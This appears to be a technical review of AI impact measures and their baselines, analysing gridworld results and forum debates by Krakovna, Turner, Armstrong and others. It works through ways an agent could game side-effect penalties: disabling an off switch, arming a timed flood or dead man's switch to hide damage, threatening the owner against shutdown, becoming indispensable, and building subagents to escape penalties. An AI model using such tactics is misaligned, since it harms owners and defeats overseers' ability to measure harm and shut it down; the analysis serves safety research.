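Turner and colleagues use a version that takes less computation because it compares the two rollouts at a single moment, k steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this version misses effects that occur after that moment. Suppose k is 9 and the agent puts a vase on a belt that takes 12 steps to carry it over the edge. At the ninth step, the vase is still whole in both rollouts. By the time the fall is within nine steps, the vase is already on the belt in the baseline too, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. A comparison at one moment also misses temporary harm, such as a power cut that starts and ends before the ninth step.

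Attainable utility covers a longer period than this, because it is the best total the agent could still earn from a state. But it overestimates how well the baseline would turn out, because it is calculated as if the agent will prevent an event whenever it still can.

Turner and colleagues tested the consequences in a gridworld called Correction. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch by touching it. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, but it can't get there without disabling the switch. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

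They explain the difficulty with a simplified case in which the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch immediately, it can earn 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next step and earn γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is the difference, 1 point, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down. If the agent waited until the second step to disable the switch, the penalty would be about 250, because by then doing nothing means shutdown.

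In the experiment, the agent with the single-step comparison disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. At those weights, no agent reached the goal in any of the tests, because the penalty for doing so exceeded the point it earned. The version that looked ahead to the ninth step left the switch alone at the default weight of 0.67. The penalty for disabling the switch was large because one of its two rollouts ended with the agent running and the other with the agent shut down. The exact length of the rollout made no difference as long as it included the relevant events.

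The test does not isolate the rollout's effect, because the agent that failed had learned by trial and error while the other planned with a perfect model. However, the calculation, which does not involve learning, also predicts the failure. The full recursive formula remains untested here. Krakovna and colleagues left it out of their off-switch experiment because their implementation assumed a deterministic environment, and the environment in that experiment was not deterministic.

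Longer rollouts also cause problems. Lindner and colleagues object that the rollout assumes the agent does nothing after its one action, so the penalty treats a jump the agent would land safely as a fall. They suggest predicting the future with the agent's actual policy instead. They also warn that many real environments are chaotic, so any action leads to a very different future from the no-op. An agent that predicts well would then receive a large penalty for every action. If the designer lowers β until the agent acts again, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage.

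### The red light

Even with a perfect rollout, the agent would be penalized for the predicted damage whether or not it later prevented it. Krakovna illustrates this with an example about a car in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020).

The agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B and gets a reward on arrival. After the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts again. There is a red light on the way, and a pedestrian is crossing. Suppose hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 10 points, leaving aside discounting and the small penalties for the car's position.

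1. At A, the agent accelerates. In the rollout from the moving car, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. In the baseline rollout, the car stays parked. The agent pays 10 points.
2. At the light, the agent can do nothing and drive on. Doing nothing is exactly what the new baseline contains, so the agent pays nothing more, and the car hits the pedestrian.
3. Alternatively, the agent can brake. The pedestrian then survives in the actual world but dies in the baseline, so braking is what deviates from the baseline. A measure that counts only losses adds nothing for saving the pedestrian, while one that also counts gains adds another 10 points.
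4. If the agent braked, it accelerates again once the road is clear. No collision follows, so it pays nothing for this.

| Stage | Runs the light | Brakes (losses only) | Brakes (losses and gains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| At the light | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Driving on to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total penalty | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Braking never lowers the penalty, and it delays the reward, so the agent runs the light. Raising β doesn't make it drive carefully. If the penalty for setting off exceeds the reward at B, the agent stays parked, even though a careful drive would have hurt nobody. For any smaller penalty, it sets off and hits the pedestrian.

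The initial inaction baseline gives the right incentive here. It compares each outcome with a world in which the car never left A and the pedestrian crossed safely. After a collision, the agent would lose 10 points at every remaining step, which it can avoid by braking. The same reasoning applies to the door that lets in the wind, an example Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use to recommend running the default policy from the start of the episode rather than from the previous step.

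Letting the agent earn back the 10 points by braking would bring interference back to the stepwise version. The formula would then reward the agent for any gain over the no-op, including the gain from taking sushi off the belt before the diner can eat it.

### When doing nothing means a crash

In the red-light example, the agent was at least penalized once for the collision. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which an agent receives almost no penalty for spilling coffee in the car it is driving. The road is winding, so the car will crash if the agent stops steering. The baseline is therefore a crash, in which the coffee would have spilled anyway.

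To estimate the size of this effect with the rollout formula, let V be 1 while the coffee is in its cup and 0 afterwards, with γ again at 0.99. In a parked car, the penalty for spilling the coffee is 1. On the winding road, if the car would crash two steps into the baseline rollout, the coffee stays in its cup for only two steps. The rollout value is then 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, so the penalty for the spill falls by 98%. Without rollouts, the penalty would still be 1 as long as the car was on the road one step later. Rollouts, which fix the problem of the falling vase, therefore make this problem worse.

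The road makes inaction dangerous, and that alone removes almost all of the penalty for being careless with the coffee. No one set up this danger, and the agent gains nothing from the coffee. An agent could also create such a default on purpose, but a bad default hides harm even when no one is trying to exploit it.

Lindner and colleagues argue that this affects any task that needs continuous control. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable because it is calculated by supposing, at every step, that the agent lets go of the controls. A baseline of doing nothing from the initial state isn't always safe either. If the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, the car is already moving in the initial state, and doing nothing from then on also leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with something like following the road, but they note that such a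 default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues similarly conclude that experts can sometimes write a safe default by hand, but that this takes time and isn't always possible.

### Delayed effects against offsetting

Krakovna's post describes a general tradeoff based on these cases. Braking at the light is a form of offsetting because it undoes the agent's earlier acceleration, so a baseline that removes every reason to offset also removes the reason to brake. The initial inaction baseline keeps the reason to brake, but also the reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The starting-state baseline avoids this tradeoff but causes interference.

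Krakovna told AXRP that the Vase results had at first convinced her the stepwise baseline was clearly better. By 2020 she preferred the initial inaction baseline, with the task reward protecting the task's results. She argues that it is reasonable to expect the reward function to describe the finished task. In the vase example, this means rewarding the agent for every step the vase is whole, which works only if the reward is larger than the penalty for the same step. With the 3-point penalty used earlier and a reward of 1 point per step, the agent would still score higher with a broken vase.

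Some evidence supports blaming the reward. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of the Vase test, the agent kept putting the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She fixed this by changing the layout so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the finished state despite its side effects. Some tasks have no finished state, only rewards that accumulate along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes the task has a reason to avoid being shut down. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, also questioned whether a reward could cover every good result of a task. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said she had no good answer to which baseline is right.

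Her post also offers a hybrid for tasks with occasional rewards. The baseline is inaction from the start of the episode, but it restarts from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, while the car's baseline stays at A until it reaches B. The designer still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, because otherwise the agent would escape the penalty for damage that hasn't happened yet.

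The comments under the post raise further problems, including one about computation. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, which suits standard reinforcement learning, while the initial inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed. Krakovna had suggested a single penalty at the start that compares the agent's whole policy with inaction. A commenter, Flo, replied that a penalty on a whole policy is no easier for standard methods to handle. Krakovna agreed and proposed running both policies for a random number of steps and comparing the results. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only requires predicting what each no-op does.

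Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written an early paper on low-impact AI, called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent's preferences now can conflict with its preferences later. He also argued that the measure must draw on knowledge of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects, and that the deviation measure should penalize the pedestrian's death more, because it removes more options. Koen Holtman doubted that counting lost options could capture how people weigh a human life against some number of pigeons or cats. Krakovna conceded that impact measures probably need some knowledge of what things mean, though an agent might learn part of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

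Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the measure should evaluate the default itself, since in the red-light case the default is a death. Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause, meaning those that would have happened if nobody had deployed it. That is a good defence of the initial inaction baseline but not of the stepwise baseline, because the agent has already caused the default by the time the car reaches the light.

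adamShimi then suggested comparing each outcome with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because it is running in the current state and being switched off would count as a large change. He suggested training a simpler policy to represent normal behaviour and using that in place of the no-op. If that policy could drive, it would steer round the bends and stop at red lights, so both the spilled coffee and the collision would count as deviations. Someone would still have to make sure that the simpler policy was safe in every state the agent might reach.

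## Making inaction catastrophic

Inaction happened to be dangerous on the winding road, but an agent can also use a commitment to make it dangerous on purpose. Once doing nothing would end in disaster, almost anything else the agent does compares well with doing nothing.

### A flood on a timer

In a hypothetical example, a cellar holds goods worth 100, and an agent working there could save time with a shortcut that ruins goods worth 30. The designers use a stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, compare the value of the goods nine steps ahead, and count only losses.

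1. At step 1, the agent arms a timer that will flood the cellar at step 20 and ruin everything in it, unless the agent resets the timer first.
2. At step 15, it takes the shortcut and ruins goods worth 30.
3. At step 19, it resets the timer, which cancels the flood.

| Step | Action | Goods nine steps later if the agent acts, then stops | Goods nine steps later if it does nothing | Measured harm |
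|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arms the timer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 15 | Ruins goods worth 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | Resets the timer | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The rollouts at step 1 end at step 10, before the flood. Both rollouts at step 15 run to step 24 and include the flood, so the goods the agent ruined would have been lost anyway. At step 19, resetting the timer saves goods worth 70, but a measure that counts only losses ignores this gain. The total score is 0, although the owner has lost goods worth 30. Without the timer, the same shortcut would have scored 30.

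The measure gives the agent no reason to reset the timer, either. If the agent let the cellar flood, it would still score 0, because doing nothing always matches the stepwise baseline. If the measure counted gains as well as losses, resetting the timer would count as a deviation of 70. The agent would then score better by letting the cellar flood, and the owner would lose 100 instead of 30.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the measured harm is 30, which is the true loss. If the agent had done nothing since the start, there would be no timer and the goods would still be worth 100.

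Full-length rollouts without discounting also remove the loophole. At step 1, one rollout ends with a flooded cellar and the other with an intact one, so the agent immediately receives a penalty of 100, and resetting the timer doesn't cancel any of it. This penalty overstates the loss, but it makes the trick pointless, since the penalty for openly ruining the goods would have been only 30. For any such device, if the rollouts reach the catastrophe, the penalty for setting it up equals the value of everything it would destroy, which is also the largest loss it could hide.

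### When the trick works

The rollout has to be too short to reach the flood from step 1 but long enough to reach it from step 15. An agent that knows the horizon can arrange this by setting a longer timer and doing the damage near the end.

Discounting can have the same effect as a short horizon. With γ at 0.99, the rollout formula given earlier assigns a penalty of about 83 for arming the 20-step timer and about 1.5 for taking the shortcut, so the total is still far more than 30. But the total would be less than 30 if the flood came at least 125 steps after the agent armed the timer and the agent took the shortcut five steps before the flood.

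This does not always give the agent a motive, because it may also discount its own future penalties. If it discounts them at the same rate as the rollouts, a penalty of 30 in the distant future shrinks too, and openly ruining the goods is still better for the agent. The trick benefits the agent only if the rollouts use a steeper discount than the agent does.

To hide all the harm, the catastrophe must also be one that would destroy the same goods the agent ruined. Suppose a third of the ruined goods, worth 10, had stood on a shelf above the waterline. They would have survived the flood, so the measured harm at step 15 would be 10. A wider catastrophe hides more damage, so an agent that causes several kinds of damage has a reason to prepare a disaster that would destroy everything.

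### A dead man's switch

In this variant, a dead man's switch, a device that goes off when its operator stops acting, replaces the timer. The agent arms it at step 1 and disarms it at step 19. In between, a single no-op immediately floods the cellar. The agent keeps busy with harmless work and takes the same shortcut at step 15.

Nine-step inaction rollouts detect this version. In these rollouts, the agent does nothing after arming the switch, and the switch floods the cellar at step 2, so the measured harm of arming it is 100.

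But Lindner and colleagues had a good reason to want rollouts that follow the agent's policy, since an inaction rollout treats every jump as a fall. One way to apply their idea to both sides of the comparison is to ask what would happen if the agent paused for one step and then resumed its policy. If the agent follows a fixed schedule, a pause at step 15 skips the shortcut instead of postponing it.

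This comparison detects the harm when the agent uses the timer. If the agent pauses at step 15, it still resets the timer at step 19 and all the goods survive, so the measured harm of the shortcut is 30. The comparison fails when the agent uses the dead man's switch. Arming the switch has a measured harm of 0 because the agent's policy never includes a pause. At step 15, a pause would flood the cellar, so ruining goods worth 30 appears to save the other 70.

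| Comparison | Timer | Dead man's switch |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 30 | 30 |
| Nine-step inaction rollouts | 0 | 100 |
| Full-length inaction rollouts, undiscounted | 100 | 100 |
| Nine-step rollouts with one pause, then the agent's policy | 30 | 0 |
| Initial inaction baseline | 30 | 30 |

The 30 in the fourth row depends on the fixed schedule. An agent that would take the shortcut at step 16 instead would score 0 with the timer too.

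Designers could run both nine-step comparisons and keep the larger result, which would catch both devices. But it would miss a dead man's switch that the agent arms at step 1 to become active only at step 12. The inaction rollouts at step 1 end too early to include a flood, and by step 15 the baseline in both comparisons is a flooded cellar.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe this incentive directly or test whether an AI system would act on it, though such work may exist. The reasons to take it seriously are the arithmetic and the gridworld experiments described earlier, in which agents exploited other flaws in their baselines. Recent designs, such as the one in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, still subtract the value of doing nothing from the value of each action. If an agent had already made a pause disastrous,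 that subtraction would make its other actions look better.

### Backup causes

Philosophers call this structure *preemption*. One cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. In a case that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise implies that Alice did him no harm.

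*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp without knowing for certain who is in it. The camp may hold rebels who are about to kill everyone in a nearby refugee camp, or it may hold the refugees. The drone bombs the camp and kills the refugees. They would have died in the rebel attack anyway, but most people would say that the drone harmed them.

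In both cases, someone else supplies the backup cause, but in the cellar the agent supplies its own and can choose one that would cause exactly the damage it intends to do.

### Holding the flood at its actual value

Theories of *actual causation* try to identify what caused a particular event, even when a backup was waiting. Beckers and colleagues use a definition with three conditions. An action rather than some alternative caused one outcome rather than another if:

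- the action and the outcome both happened;
- switching to the alternative would have changed the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were;
- no smaller part of the action would satisfy the second condition.

The second condition deals with the backup. Eve did not rob Bob. If we hold that fixed and Alice does not rob him either, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft caused the loss. Likewise, the cellar never flooded. If we hold that fixed and replace the shortcut at step 15 with a pause, the goods are still worth 100. The shortcut therefore caused them to be worth 70 rather than 100, whichever device the agent armed.

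Beckers and colleagues also count an action as harm only if its outcome is worse than a default level of utility. With the default at 100, the shortcut is harmful. But if someone set a lower default after the agent had armed the device, because a flood was now expected, the shortcut would again not count as harm.

This approach also treats a failure to act as a possible cause. An agent that lets the timer run out causes the flood, because it could have reset the timer. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that takes the default action never does harm, so letting the flood happen scores 0 whenever the default is to do nothing.

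However, Beckers and colleagues leave room for an excuse that an agent could exploit. In their main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit the car within eight seconds, but the driver, Bob, needs ten to take control. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, who would have been more badly injured if it had done nothing. Their definition counts this as harm because the collision never happened and, holding that fixed, Bob would have been uninjured if the car had not hit the fence. But it is not *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue that harming Bob was justified.

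The maker of the cellar agent could offer the same defence. If the only options at step 15 are the shortcut and a pause, the shortcut is harmful but not strictly harmful, because pausing would have flooded the cellar. The defence works even though the agent created the emergency. It fails once the model includes a third option, carrying on with harmless work. That would have left goods worth 100, so the shortcut becomes strictly harmful. The result for Bob changes in the same way if the model includes alerting him and if he is right that he could have swerved safely.

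Suppose the agent builds a stricter device, which floods the cellar at step 15 unless the agent takes the shortcut. At that point, none of its options would save all the goods. Under actual causation, the result still counts as harm, but only in comparison with a dry cellar that the agent could no longer bring about.

Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield object to comparisons of this kind in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (2026). In their example, an alarm sounds too late for a person to abort a process. An analyst using a standard causal model can still set "the person aborts" to true and conclude that the person could have prevented the accident. Chakraborty and colleagues would count an alternative only if the agent had the time, information, authority and resources to carry it out.

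They accept that this shifts attention from the person to whatever made the response time so short, such as the speed of the automation. In the cellar, the same reasoning shifts attention back to step 1, where the agent removed its own harmless options. A check that looks only at step 15 must either use an alternative the agent did not have or accept its excuse.

### Choosing which effects count

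Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently. The general version of their definition measures harm along chosen causal paths. Alice's theft affects Bob along two paths, by taking his clubs and by stopping Eve from taking them. To find the direct harm, they block the second path by keeping Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Bob would then still have his clubs without Alice's theft. If having the clubs has a utility of 1 and losing them has a utility of 0, the harm is 1.

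The same method works for the dead man's switch. The shortcut ruins goods worth 30 and also prevents the flood by keeping the agent busy. When the second path is blocked, the flood stays absent and the harm is 100 − 70 = 30.

Someone still has to decide which paths to block, and Richens and colleagues show that a causal model alone is not enough to make that decision. They compare two stories. In one, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two stories have the same causal structure and the same values for Bob's outcome: 2 if neither Alice nor Eve acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does.

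Alice does a harm of 1 in both stories if the path through Eve is blocked, and no harm in either if all paths are included. Richens and colleagues think that the theft was harmful and the shooting was not, so they block the path in the first story and include it in the second. Their reason for treating the stories differently is that Alice fired because of the effect on Eve.

Beckers and colleagues criticise this freedom. They agree that a suitable choice of paths gives the same answer as actual causation in the preemption cases, but they doubt that it always will. They want a principled rule for choosing. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers face the same choice when they measure the effect of a treatment, and that using one formula for every situation gives wrong answers in other cases.

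The freedom is a weakness when an agent is under a harm penalty, because the agent benefits if the path through the flood counts. A rule based on the agent's purpose would not help, because the agent could truthfully say that it took the shortcut partly to avoid a pause, just as Alice fired to prevent torture. The important difference is that Alice did not arrange for Eve to capture Bob. A better rule might block any path that runs through a danger the agent created, but applying it requires a record of the agent's earlier actions, which a measure that scores each step separately does not have.

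### Threats and offers

Philosophers who study coercion face a similar problem, because the same proposal can be a threat or an offer depending on the baseline. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off than the baseline if they agree. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces much of the modern discussion to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires.

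In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day, he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should beat or own the slave. A similar problem arises when someone demands payment to save a drowning man. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, explains that the demand is a threat if people normally rescue the drowning and an offer if they normally don't.

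The cellar agent could make such a proposal by telling the owner at step 16 that the cellar will stay dry as long as nobody switches the agent off. This is an offer to protect goods worth 70 if the baseline is the cellar with the device armed, but a threat if the baseline is the cellar before step 1. Under the stepwise baseline it counts as an offer, because the danger is already part of the background in each new comparison.

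Nozick's solution was to use the baseline that the recipient prefers. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) illustrates this with a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 but now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morality may require him to supply no drug at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick measures the proposal against that arrangement and calls it a threat. The owner of the cellar would likewise prefer the baseline without the device. But Kiener notes that critics object to giving the recipient's preference such a central role.

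Other philosophers look at what the proposer has done. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), from the same course, describes Harry Frankfurt's *subtraction baseline*, which removes the proposer's intervention from the course of events. This baseline closely resembles the initial inaction baseline, which removes everything the agent has done.

Zimmerman argues for a baseline that requires no moral judgement. In a robbery, he asks what the victim could have done if the robber had made no proposal. He also holds that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better. As Kiener explains, an employer who offers a badly paid job while preventing someone from looking for work elsewhere is coercing them. This condition fits the cellar case well, since the agent offers protection from a danger it created. It also suits a formal measure, because whether the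 agent blocked a better alternative is a causal question that a model of the world could help answer.

### Becoming indispensable

Inaction can become harmful because people come to depend on an agent, even if the agent builds no device for that purpose. Krakovna and colleagues equate a no-op with switching the agent off, so the more people depend on the agent, the worse the stepwise baseline becomes and the more damage the agent can do without any measured harm.

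Suppose an agent pays the wages of a company's 5,000 employees. In the first month, clerks could take over immediately if it stopped, so the measured harm of an error that delays 500 payments is 500 late payments. Three years later, the clerks have left, and stopping the agent would delay all 5,000 payments. The measured harm of the same error is now 0, because those 500 payments would also have been late if the agent had stopped.

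Naiff and Goel expect this problem wherever a sudden interruption does damage. In the payroll case, nobody intended to create the problem. The agent did its job well, and the managers decided they no longer needed the clerks.

The dependence is harder to catch than the flood because no single action corresponds to arming a timer. One more punctual payment hardly affects the managers' plans, so comparing it with a no-op gives a penalty close to zero. In the initial inaction baseline, the company still has its clerks, so that baseline would count the 500 late payments. After three years, though, it may be hard to say what the company would have looked like without the agent.

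The dependence also makes shutdown look harmful. If the managers judge their own decision by the same kind of measure, with "keep the agent running" as the default, switching it off counts as causing 5,000 late payments, while leaving it on counts as causing no harm. They may then tolerate errors that would have led them to replace the agent in its first month. An agent that earns reward for as long as it runs would benefit from this reluctance, whether or not it planned for this.

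Some systems are indispensable for good reasons. A hospital ventilator's controller cannot safely stop once a patient depends on it, and that is no sign of manipulation. Zimmerman's point about blocked alternatives helps separate such cases from baseline gaming. A payroll agent that stores records in a form only it can use makes its own absence more harmful, whereas keeping the records readable and its procedures up to date would leave the company able to replace it.

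Designers could also replace the no-op with handing control to a person. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can delegate to a human at any step. The proposal's baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. For a car on a winding road, the baseline would be a human driver instead of an empty seat. At the payroll company, the result depends on when the delegation begins. If it begins on the first day, the clerks never stop paying wages, and the agent's error still counts as harm. If it begins after three years, nobody is left who knows how to do the work.

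## Restricting one's own options and building subagents

The cellar agent used a commitment to change what its inaction would lead to. A commitment can also change what an agent will be able to do later. This matters for penalties like attainable utility, which depend on how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards, even if it never does. The agent may be able to lower such a penalty by closing off options it would never have used.

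Stuart Armstrong described this problem in a series of forum posts in 2020. In one example, a robot blocks its own path. In others, an agent builds a *subagent*, a separate system whose actions do not count as the agent's own.

### A robot that blocks its own path

A robot in a gridworld earns a reward of r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is p, which the robot earns the first time it stands on a red button. It has no other reason to go there. The baseline is stepwise.

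From m steps away, the most the robot could get from the red button is pγᵐ, and any step that changes this amount adds the difference to the penalty. On the short route to the blue button, which takes eight steps, the robot starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three and ends seven steps away. Approaching the red button adds p(γ³ − γ⁷) to the penalty, and moving away adds the same amount. A long route of 46 steps takes the robot as far as 30 steps from the red button and also incurs a penalty, because the attainable utility penalty counts losses of ability as well as gains.

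Armstrong then lets the robot instantly block itself from moving south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30. To reach the red button, the robot would now have to wait three squares north of it until the block ended. The most it could get from the button falls to pγⁿ⁺³, and the robot incurs a penalty for the reduction. But it can then take the short route with no further penalty, because walking past the button no longer lets it press the button sooner.

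With r = 2, p = 1 and n = 31, the totals are:

| Course of action | Reward minus penalty | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | −0.27 | 1.01 |
| Long route | rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.42 | −0.78 |
| Block itself, then short route | rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) | 0.13 | 0.80 |

When γ is 0.8, the robot does best by blocking itself, and without that option it would stay where it was. When γ is 0.95, it does better to take the short route without blocking itself. Armstrong's claim that self-blocking is better than either route for any discount factor below 1 therefore holds only for some discount factors. The sizes of r and p don't affect the choice between blocking and simply taking the short route, because both options earn the same reward and both penalties are proportional to p. When n is 31, the ranking changes at a γ of about 0.91. Above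 that, being three steps from the button is worth little more than being seven steps away, so walking past the button brings a smaller penalty than losing access to it for 34 turns.

These formulas discount the reward but not the penalties. Discounting the penalties too would not change which option is best in each column.

A weaker form of the general argument still holds. When a penalty depends on an ability, the agent can avoid later penalties by giving up that ability. This benefits the agent if it loses less than the penalties would have subtracted. Attainable utility discourages this by penalizing losses of ability as well as gains. If it penalized only gains, blocking would incur no penalty and would score higher than the short route at every discount factor below 1.

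The fixed baselines create the same incentive. Both compare the robot with one that stayed seven steps from the red button, so the penalty at distance m is p|γ⁷ − γᵐ|. The robot can lower its penalty on the short route by making sure it can never reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

Armstrong calls this behaviour time-inconsistent. People usually restrict their future options to stop themselves from doing something they expect to want to do, such as spending their savings. The robot, however, would never go south even if it could. It blocks the move only because the penalty is calculated as if it might.

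### The source of the inconsistency

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) considers two explanations: that the stepwise baseline resets at every step, and that attainable utility depends on the agent's best available policy for each auxiliary reward.

To decide between them, he writes the penalty as a function of the environment, the agent's available actions, the current state and the baseline state. He then asks what would happen if the available actions made no difference. Under a fixed baseline, the agent cannot affect the baseline state, so the penalty would be an ordinary reward based on the current state. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty would depend on the current and previous states, as rewards often do. The agent would not gain by removing its own actions in either case. The cause is therefore the search for the agent's best policy, whose result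 changes when the agent has fewer actions to choose from, rather than the resetting baseline.

Rohin Shah, who wrote about the example for the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that attainable utility normally gives a consistent reward. The inconsistency appears because the example treats the block as outside the environment. If the state includes a variable recording whether the robot can go south, the reward is consistent again, but it now depends on that variable, so the robot still gains by changing it. In Shah's version, the same problem is a badly chosen reward, since designers do not want an agent to score better just by restricting itself.

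Armstrong makes a similar point. An agent that cannot delete the action "go south" may still be able to enter a state where going south has no effect. Its preferences are then consistent over time, but it behaves as before. A commenter asked whether an agent can have a free action, such as breaking its own legs, that the model of its environment leaves out. If it can, the model is incomplete, and adding the action leads back to Shah's version.

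### Doing nothing while a subagent acts

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong treats subagents as an especially clear case of self-restriction. An agent that hands a task to a separate system can limit itself severely and still get the task done.

With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, an agent that has built a subagent can avoid further penalties by doing nothing for ever. The actual state is then always identical to the baseline state, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. Armstrong notes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) that this applies to every deviation measure, because the distance between two identical states is always zero. The subagent only has to make sure that the agent can go on doing nothing. The argument assumes a deterministic world. With chance events, the two states could differ at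 random, and the penalty would partly measure that randomness.

The agent could still incur a penalty while building the subagent. But with attainable utility, building the subagent adds nothing to the penalty if the subagent would neither help nor hinder the agent in pursuing an auxiliary reward. Armstrong shows that this is possible in his gridworlds. For more complicated environments, he argues only that nobody has shown it to be impossible and that a very capable agent could probably find a way.

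Krakovna replied that this was a problem of delayed effects, which a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses even when there is no subagent. With inaction rollouts, the subagent's later acts would appear in the rollout from the actual state but not in the one from the baseline state. The agent would then escape the penalty only if its subagent never achieved any of the auxiliary rewards. She suggested choosing rewards that make this unlikely, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the agent created the subagent.

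Armstrong answered that rollouts effectively replace the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent, and that this baseline has its own weakness. He added that a penalty for creating the subagent may not be enough to prevent it. The agent is penalized once and never again, so creating the subagent could still incur a smaller total penalty than any other way of completing the task.

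Krakovna agreed that the two penalties needed comparing, and she used the winding road to explain why building a subagent might incur a smaller penalty. An agent that built a subagent to do the driving would avoid the penalty that a stepwise baseline with rollouts can impose each time the agent steers away from a crash. She regarded this as a general flaw in inaction rollouts that still needed fixing.

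In *(In)action rollouts* (2020), Armstrong argued that even rollouts could fail if the subagent could tell whether it was in the real future or in one imagined to calculate the penalty. Krakovna doubted that a subagent could keep the penalty down for every auxiliary reward at once unless it did nothing. She asked for a worked example, and Armstrong agreed that the posts needed examples. He accepted in a later illustrated post, corrected after a commenter found a mistake, that the trick fails when the rollouts assume inaction. The agent really is doing nothing by then, so the subagent cannot tell the two futures apart.

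### Power gained and power lost

Under the initial inaction baseline, the effect of a subagent depends on the deviation measure, and Armstrong compares three. Relative reachability and attainable utility are *indexical*, meaning they depend on what the agent itself could do. The third, *twenty billion questions*, comes from an earlier paper he wrote with Benjamin Levinstein and depends only on the state of the world. The designers draw up a very long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, two examples from Naiff and Goel's review. The agent predicts what each figure would have been without it and incurs a penalty for any difference. Building a subagent doesn't reduce this penalty, because a change counts the same whoever causes it.

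For an indexical measure, each auxiliary reward has three relevant values:

- the amount that the agent and subagent will actually achieve;
- the most the agent could achieve if it tried, given how the subagent would respond;
- the most they could achieve if both of them tried.

The amounts cannot decrease from one line to the next, and the penalty uses only the middle one. Suppose the three amounts are 4, 10 and 1,000, and the agent could have achieved 10 in the baseline. The penalty is zero, even though the agent and its subagent could together achieve 1,000, a hundred times the baseline amount.

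A penalty on losses still works. If the agent could achieve at least 10, so could the pair, so a floor on the agent's ability is also a floor on the pair's. A penalty on gains is much weaker, because it keeps the actual amount from rising above 10 but does not limit what the pair could do. A rule meant to stop the agent from gaining a power therefore only stops the pair from using that power in ways that raise an auxiliary reward.

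Armstrong illustrates this with another pair of buttons. The agent starts eight turns from the red button and is penalized only for gains, so it must never come closer if it is to avoid a penalty. It therefore needs a 28-turn detour to reach the blue button. A subagent can go straight there in nine turns, passing right beside the red button. The penalty stays at zero because the agent itself is still eight turns away from the red button.

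The agent gains from building the subagent if doing so takes fewer than 19 turns. With γ at 0.95 and a reward of 1, the detour is worth about 0.24. Building the subagent in five turns would raise this to about 0.49.

The agent has to give up some control over the subagent. If the subagent obeyed it, the agent could order the subagent onto the red button, and that would count as an ability of the agent. The subagent also cannot press the red button itself. If it were heading there, the agent could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and the penalty would rise as the subagent came closer.

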